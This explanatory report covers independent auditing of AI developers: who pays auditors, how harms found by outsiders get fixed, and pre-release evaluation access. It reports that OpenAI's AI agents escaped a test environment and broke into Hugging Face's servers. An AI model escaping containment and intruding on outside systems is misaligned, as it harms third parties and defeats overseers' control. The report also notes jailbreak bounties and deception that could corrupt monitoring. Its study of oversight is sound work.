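Employees who talk to auditors can also take risks. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. One of them linked his dismissal directly to his dealings with METR.

That July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said the company gave him no more details.

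In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Balesni wrote separately that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

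OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can be authorized to speak to an evaluator and still share something the company wanted to keep private. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less, and an evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less. A written agreement on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and the employees.

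## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may go easy on a company that chose it and pays it, even if it has full access and helpful staff to interview. People in the field call this arrangement "auditee-pays", and it is normal in finance, food safety and much environmental regulation.

A company that needs an audit asks several firms for bids, and each firm knows that the company will need another audit next year. One has a reputation for finding expensive problems, so the company hires another. The strict firm must then soften its approach or find other work, and the market fills with auditors whom clients like. Reports can grow lenient without bribes or outright lies, because an auditor can take fewer samples, accept a manager's explanation too readily or describe a serious fault as minor. Brundage and colleagues point out that the bias can be unconscious.

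### Enron and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

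Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron supplied less than 1% of the more than $8 billion a year that its auditor, Andersen, took in worldwide. The partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did, so a limit on any one client's share of the firm's revenue would not have caught the problem.

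The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of US public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate bonds backed by home loans, and a bank that disliked the rating it expected could take its business to another agency. Many bonds with the highest rating later failed.

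### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These scandals suggest that auditors write more lenient reports when the companies they audit pay them, but they can't show what the same auditors would have done under different rules. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, comes much closer to showing this. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions on three visits and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

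The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

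Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 plants into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system worked like this:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
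- Staff from engineering colleges measured the pollution again after 20% of the visits, typically within a week. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, summarizes the results in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust from their chimneys), when 59% did. They reported nearly three quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of reports falsely showed a plant in compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

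The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another), or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The average plant's particulate emissions dropped from more than 250 parts per million to less than 200, which was still above the limit of 150.

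Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from hiring more honest people. But the trial can't show which rule mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together and nearly doubled the auditors' pay.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $580 more per plant each year, including $180 for the repeat measurements. They valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant but called their estimates tentative.

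In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state. Plants still pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random and the price is fixed. The evidence of lower emissions comes from the trial, in which the audits were paid for with research funds.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were qualified, served limited terms and could lose their certificates, but many still filed false reports. AI evaluators rely on similar safeguards, some of them voluntary. The Gujarat trial is good evidence that such rules may do little while the company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

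The repeat measurements are harder to reproduce for AI audits. Two technicians using the same equipment on the same chimney should get about the same reading, and the law sets the maximum. A few AI tests come close to this. If a developer kept an unchanged copy of each model, a second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's hacking tests and compare the scores, allowing for some variation between runs.

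No instrument can measure the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions. Two honest experts may read the same files and disagree, so a regulator could not tell which had been lenient. If it paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion, it would reward them for guessing what the other expert would write.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do one another's jobs. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models, and many of them specialize. A lottery could send biologists to test a model's hacking skills, so it would have to draw from a short list of qualified teams in each field.

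Training more auditors would make it easier to assign them by lottery, but it could make audits worse if companies still chose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite Bolton and others (2012), who found that more competition between credit rating agencies made the information worse.

The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, and almost 10% of them had lost their water or electricity for a time in the year before the trial. About 30% of the plants in each group still filed no audit report, and many of those went unpunished. An AI developer that doesn't want an outside evaluation can often decline it, so changing who pays would achieve less without some power to require the audit.

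### Fees from the developer

Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, generally asks the organizations that hire it for a market-rate fee. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, at least until the field develops a better system. It refuses fees that depend on the result and accepts no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

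SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but have no authority to remove results for being unfavorable. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private, so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on questions its developer might have seen.

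SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators founded in December 2025. The standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how much it affected the findings.

Under this model the developer pays for testing, as critics of the industry think it should. But Brundage and colleagues warn that banning payments that depend on an audit's results is not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on those results. They recommend borrowing further rules from accounting, such as waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit.

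Some of these rules are hard to follow because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, auditors often count as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10 or 15% of their annual fees. An AI auditor that worked equally for five developers would get 20% from each. It could take on other clients to lower that share, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Many qualified experts also own shares from a previous job at a developer, and they may be unable to sell them quickly because the company is private.

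A lenient audit becomes more valuable to the developer if it also helps in court. Brundage and colleagues list possible legal evidence among the benefits of audits for developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Several contributors to the Brundage paper work for evaluators that could profit from a bigger market for audits, which makes the paper's doubts about company fees more credible. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors, but recommends no particular alternative because it found little evidence on how well any of them works.

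### Donations

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes mainly from donations, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks and tests AI models, relies heavily on one donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Epoch's page *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

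When donors fund an audit, they pay to have the developer's models checked instead of the developer. Donors may lose interest or own shares in a developer, and their preferences help decide which harms get attention.

Donations may also be too small to cover competitive salaries. METR's founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

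An evaluator that takes no fees can still depend on developers. METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers and needs their permission to see private information. When it assessed AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, it let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that it offered this partly because its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that the same concern affected how hard it argued over redactions.

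METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not defend well and that mattered little to its overall assessment. A careful auditor might do the same even with no relationship to protect. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because it disclosed them. Still, an AI developer can quietly withdraw from an audit when it dislikes where the audit is heading, which a plant in the Gujarat trial could not do.

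### Government budgets

Taxpayers pay when a government institute does the testing. The institute's income doesn't depend on pleasing developers, and a law could give it the right to demand access. But its budget depends on politicians, who may also want AI companies to invest. Even the relatively well-funded UK AI Security Institute faces a budget cut.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and retain enough specialists or keep up with the pace of AI development. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution has too much power over AI. Their argument is stronger for routine audits than for tests involving weapons, where governments have secret information that private firms lack.

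Another part of the Gujarat study suggests that adding inspectors may not be enough to reduce pollution. The researchers hired retired staff of the regulator to make extra visits to some plants, which raised the average there from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. The regulator sent those plants more citations and threatened more of them with closure, but it didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties. The preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

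### A levy on the industry

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is comparable to what large US companies pay their financial auditors.

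An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Developers would still pay for testing, in amounts that grow with their spending. Of the AI plans, this is the closest to what Gujarat did.

The main difference is that joining would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked its evaluator could stop paying, and one that never joined would save money while its competitors paid for the tests. The fund's managers might also avoid evaluators who upset the largest contributors, so the fund would have the same conflict of interest as an evaluator paid directly by a developer.

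A compulsory levy would deal with the first two problems. US public companies already have to help fund the accounting oversight board, though that money pays for supervising auditors, not for the audits. A government that collected an AI levy would still have to keep the industry from controlling how the money is spent.

### Insurers

Insurance has paid for safety inspections before. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The TÜV organizations, which now inspect products from cars to medical devices, grew out of that association.

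An insurer that covers a developer has good reason to want an honest audit, because it will lose money if it underestimates the risk. Brundage and colleagues identify insurers and regulators as payers with a stronger interest in accurate assessment than the developer has. The developer would still pay for the audit through its premiums, and a lower premium for a safer model would give it a reason to pay for repairs too.

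This works only for harms that an insurer expects to pay for. If patients never learn that a chatbot gave them worse advice because of their names, they won't claim, and the insurer has no reason to hire someone to look for the bias. A flaw in a widely used model could also hurt customers worldwide at once and bankrupt the insurer. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harms from their policies. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws.

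### Rewarding auditors for what they find

Whoever pays the auditor must also decide what to pay for. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market" in which governments license private regulators and every AI company must hire one. Governments would set the goals, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them.

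*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how government rewards for catching unsafe companies can backfire. In the model, an auditor chooses whether to invest in good testing. Companies can see its choice, and in the cases that matter most, they behave safely only if it has invested. An auditor with good tests therefore has no unsafe companies to catch. If the government pays only for catches, that auditor loses money and stops investing, and the companies go back to taking risks.

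In a simplified example with made-up numbers, careful auditing costs 1 unit more than careless auditing, and the government has 3 units to offer for each company.

| What the government pays for | Careful auditor earns | Careless auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Every audit | 2 | 3 |
| Only violations caught | −1 | 0 |
| Every audit, unless the auditor missed something (government discovers half of misses) | 2 | 1.5 |
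| Every audit, unless the auditor missed something (government discovers a quarter of misses) | 2 | 2.25 |

Bova recommends always paying auditors except when evidence emerges that they missed unsafe behavior they should have found. In this example, careful work pays better whenever:

payment × chance that the government discovers a miss > extra cost of careful work

With a payment of 3 and an extra cost of 1, the government has to discover more than a third of misses. It could pay more to make up for weak monitoring, but if it discovered no misses, no payment would be large enough. Bova likewise concludes that the government would need a strong ability to monitor the market itself.

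In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors' work by repeating their measurements, and the second-year bonuses rewarded accuracy instead of the number of violations an auditor reported. For AI, a government could discover some of the faults auditors missed by rerunning tests or investigating incidents. That would work best for common faults, because a missed fault that is rare and catastrophic might not be discovered until it caused a catastrophe.

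In the model, Bova also assumes that the government can force companies to hire an auditor and that companies can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Bova finds that strong incentives can make auditors slow companies down for little benefit when the real risk is low. Nobody knows in advance which AI models are low-risk, so a government would have to set the payments before it knew how much caution was justified.

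## What happens after an outsider finds a harm

An audit only produces a finding. The developer must then learn of it and repair the model, and someone must test whether the repair worked. Software security handles this through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, the maker confirms it and works on a fix, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period. The delay gives the maker time to protect its users, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry. Findings about AI have no such settled process, and they can stall at any of these steps.

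### The companies that Gender Shades named

In one early case, the steps worked unusually well. For an audit called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii sold them to other businesses. The test photographs showed members of parliament, split fairly evenly between men and women and between lighter and darker skin. All three programs did worst on women with darker skin.

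The auditors borrowed from the way security researchers report flaws, warning the companies privately before the findings became public. On December 19, 2017, they sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a draft that didn't name the companies. The New York Times published the story, with the names, about seven weeks later. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the private warning, and Microsoft and Megvii each took about six months.

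Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
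| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies' error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Nobody had given the companies the test photographs, so they could not have trained their programs on those images.

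It is tempting to credit the publicity for all of this, but that would require a comparison the study could not make:

Effect of naming = (improvement at named companies) − (improvement at similar companies that nobody named)

Raji and Buolamwini could measure improvement only at the three named companies. They had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, which might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The auditors had also picked the three companies partly for their market share, and large sellers may update their products more often. IBM's new version came out so soon after the warning that work on it may have begun before then.

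Still, the largest gains came in the group the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Amazon had similar resources but still misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. Publicity probably explains some of the improvement, though the study can't show how much.

The second round of testing also checked the companies' own claims. IBM had run its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

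The researchers tested the programs twice, and the companies fixed them. Some of the burden of those fixes fell on members of the public. To make its programs fairer, IBM built a dataset of more varied faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to take part in facial recognition research.

The repair was also narrow, since a company can fix the publicized fault and leave a related one in place. NIST, the US standards agency, later tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

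### The abuse images in LAION-5B

A company that sells access to a program can replace it for every customer at once. LAION had given away its dataset of more than five billion image links, so it had much less control over any repair.

David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B in September 2023. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had tipped him off after seeing suspicious keywords. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images as early as 2021, according to public chats cited in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

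*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how Thiel's team searched for abuse images without viewing them. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes, short codes that computers calculate from known abuse images. An ordinary hash matches only an exact copy of a file, while a perceptual hash can still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. The team used both kinds, then searched for images similar to the matches. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

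The Stanford Internet Observatory team reported the web addresses of the child abuse images to child-protection centers in the United States and Canada, according to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. This was a sensible way to get the images themselves off the web. But LAION (2024) complained that it heard about the finding from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, as soon as it was told.

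LAION had a fair complaint by the standards of software security, since a private warning would have let it stop distributing the links sooner. But that warning would not have reached everyone who had already downloaded the data, and they needed to know too. Thiel warned in his report that anyone holding a full copy probably had thousands of illegal images.

### Cleaning the dataset

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. The British and Canadian child-protection groups had supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with hashes it had calculated in 2023 for the dataset's images, so its staff never had to open a suspicious link. It removed 2,236 links, some of which no longer worked.

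LAION's upper bound of 2,236 links to suspected abuse images holds only for images already on somebody's list, and mostly for exact copies, because LAION did not use perceptual hashes. As a precaution, LAION also removed about 65 million image links whose captions contained suspicious keywords and which an automated filter rated very likely to be unsafe. This probably caught some images the lists had missed.

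*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. But a university group, two charities and LAION, a nonprofit, did much of the work of finding and removing the abuse images in the dataset. The charities could make their lists only because their staff had already examined abuse images, a burden that no AI company records in its accounts.

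LAION also had to persuade other people to clean their copies. It published simple instructions for comparing an old copy with the new list and deleting every link that the new list lacks. The deleted links include millions that lead to ordinary pictures, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones lead to abuse. LAION could not make people follow the instructions, and it had no way to know who had. CommonPool, another large public dataset, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both drew on the same web archive, but removing a link from one doesn't remove it from the other.

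### The models already trained on it

Deleting a picture from a dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Thiel therefore asked for what he called "tainted models" to be withdrawn. The most important was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway had built with funding from Stability AI.

In August 2024, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed the model that month, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked why it was still there. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models and did not mention the abuse images in the training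 data.

Everyone involved had a reason to see the problem as someone else's. Stability AI said it had not released or maintained that version. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not taken the model down and referred further questions to Runway. Civitai, a site where users share image models, still offered the model and hundreds of others built from it. Civitai said it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

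The withdrawal also did not last. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers an exact copy of the file, which the organization says it keeps for technical reasons such as testing old models. According to a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, which Partnership on AI (2024) published that November, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular tools for making abuse images in the dark web communities devoted to such images.

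Removing abuse images from the training data would probably not have been enough to prevent this. Thiel acknowledged in the report that a model could combine what it had learned about sex with what it had learned about children, even without having seen abuse images. A developer would also have to filter out adult pornography or add safeguards that are difficult to remove. Stable Diffusion came with a filter, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off.

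In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues contrast this with DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI filtered sexual images from the model's training data and blocked many requests. Some people got around these measures, but the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make fake intimate images of particular people.

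They also found that the choices that had caused trouble in 2022 were causing it again with video models three years later, after a great deal of publicity. They searched Civitai and an archive of its content for ten popular families of open-weight video models. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the results for sexual content and 41% of the other results. Search results are a rough measure of use, and sexual content is not always abusive.

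The people in the pictures bear most of the harm. Kamachee and colleagues report that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The reports also cover other kinds of exploitation, such as guides to grooming, and some of the increase may come from better reporting. Liability law governs any compensation for the victims.

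### Sexualized images from Grok

Researchers needed hash lists and several months to find the abuse images in LAION-5B, but anyone on the social network X could see what its chatbot, Grok, was producing at the end of 2025. On December 29, X added a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. Users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

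Two groups counted the images separately. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated for The New York Times that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days and sorted it with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualized:

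Estimated total = 0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million images

With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point in either direction. Sorting mistakes and disagreements about what counts as sexualized are bigger concerns. The center's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, close to the newspaper's, which makes both more believable. The center's estimate that about 23,000 images appeared to show children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

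X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14, according to the news service Newswav. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting and shameful" before the further limits came in, and that Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok.

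Both counts came out on January 22, so they can't have prompted either restriction. The pressure more likely came from governments and from the images, which were public. The nonprofit's sample ended on January 8, the day before the first restriction, so it could not show whether the restrictions worked. Testing that would have required someone willing to keep asking Grok to undress people, or a second sample taken after the restrictions.

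A charity and a newspaper paid to estimate a number that X and xAI could presumably have counted from their own records. A much greater burden fell on the women and children in the pictures. One schoolgirl had posted a selfie taken before school, and Grok turned it into a picture of her in a bikini.

### How seldom audits aim at consequences

Most audits attract far less attention than these cases did, and many auditors do not seem to ask for any particular consequence. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 14% of the abstracts mentioned accountability. Among audits of datasets, 9% mentioned accountability and 39% mentioned bias.

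Counting words in abstracts is a crude way to measure what academics want, since they can demand a recall without using the word "accountability". But the researchers who counted the words also read the papers, and found that academics rarely paired their results with demands for concrete change. Universities reward publication, and academics can publish whether or not the company responds.

Journalists' audits had more impact than those of any other group examined. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favored rich patients in cities. It also contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for housing ads. Civil rights groups got results through the courts. Britain's data protection regulator had the power to issue fines, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million.

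The comparison is skewed in journalists' favor because Birhane and colleagues compared a broad sample of academic papers with the work of two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field. An average newspaper story about AI may achieve as little as an average conference paper. The examples still fit Bovens' definition of accountability, since the successful auditors usually had the backing of a court, a regulator or a large audience.

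HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product and decided what the auditor would examine. It did not announce that it would stop analyzing applicants' faces until a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

Birhane and colleagues advise auditors to name a specific company and say exactly what it should change. The advice is sensible, but it relies heavily on the Gender Shades audit, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji worked on both their study and the repeat of that audit.

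Auditors who want to follow the advice may also lack the tools. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) examined 390 AI auditing tools and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or campaigning for changes. The interviewees often adapted existing tools or built their own, which adds to their employers' testing costs.

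### A reporting system borrowed from software security

Even a researcher with a clear demand may not know where to send it. A customer service address is no use for a 30-page finding about racial bias, and a security team may reject the finding because it doesn't involve a security breach. Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier proposed the safe harbor for researchers, addressed this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

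They proposed a standard form on which an outsider would describe the flaw, the systems affected and how to reproduce it, so that a developer could quickly check the claim and judge its urgency. Developers would run programs that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, including harmful answers and security holes, and would protect people who report in good faith from legal action. A shared system would send each report to everyone who might need it.

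Sharing reports matters for AI because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too. With LAION-5B, a coordinator could have warned LAION, Runway, Stability AI and Hugging Face in confidence on the same day, but it could not have recalled the copies. For Grok, a confidential report would have made little difference because the problem was already public.

The approach draws on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders for the flaws they report. The Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that Buolamwini founded, had already published a report on using bounties to find harms caused by algorithms. A bounty shifts some of the cost of testing to the developer, but someone who spends a month looking and finds nothing earns nothing.

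AI flaws are also harder to report and fix than software bugs. A security hole either lets an attacker in or doesn't, and the maker can usually close it with a patch. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to some patients might do so in only 2% of conversations, and the developer may dispute whether this counts as a flaw. Retraining the model could make other answers worse, so a 90-day deadline for fixing the problem may suit a patch but be too short for a model.

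Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Some already gave researchers limited legal protection, and some have offered rewards. In 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on questions about biology. These programs pay outsiders to find the dangers that the companies already test for most. A researcher who documented the bad medical advice would not qualify for either reward, and the developer would still decide whether to fix the problem.

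## How independent evaluation before release works

Bounties mostly pay outsiders to attack products that people already use. If an outsider finds a serious fault before release, the developer can repair the model, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back before any customer depends on it. Frontier developers already let outsiders test some models before release, but they do so voluntarily and set most of the terms.

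### A voluntary test from start to finish

The developer first decides whether to invite outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a process in which a company's own staff assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can add to either stage "where appropriate", and the developer decides when their involvement is appropriate.

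The evaluator then receives a version of the model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently this was often the final version, shortly before release. Sometimes it is an early snapshot, such as the one of Opus 5 that the UK AI Security Institute tested by having it attack a simulated network. Testing an early snapshot leaves the developer more time to fix problems, but the developer keeps training the model, so the final version may behave differently. Testing the final version avoids this but leaves little time to act on the results.

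Outside evaluators usually get access to a model for a few weeks at most before its release. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One developer reported more than three weeks and another more than two. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited time, access and information can make evaluations less rigorous.

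Evaluators mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. They usually send their test questions to the developer's servers, so the developer could read them and train a later model to do well on them. In August 2026 the auditing nonprofit AVERI reported testing Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that this pilot used hardware checks and redacted parts of the code to keep each side's secrets from the other. The evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the setup.

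Publication terms vary. The options in the Future of Life Institute's survey ranged from evaluators publishing without the company's approval to the company publishing the report itself after a review.

OpenAI reports that outside tests have shaped its release decisions, and the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But the evaluators cannot stop a launch, and the institute has no legal power even to demand access to a model.

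On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without giving the British testing institute early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute regained early access after 17 days, when the new models had been out for more than two weeks.

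The public knew little about the American review that came first. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September 9 the White House had previewed its voluntary framework to selected technology companies but had not published it. More than two dozen organizations asked for its release in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead. Without the framework, outsiders could not tell what the government tested or what a model had to do to pass.

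### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to carry a label showing how much confidence it deserves, and they define four levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, mostly through black-box access, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take great skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
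| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
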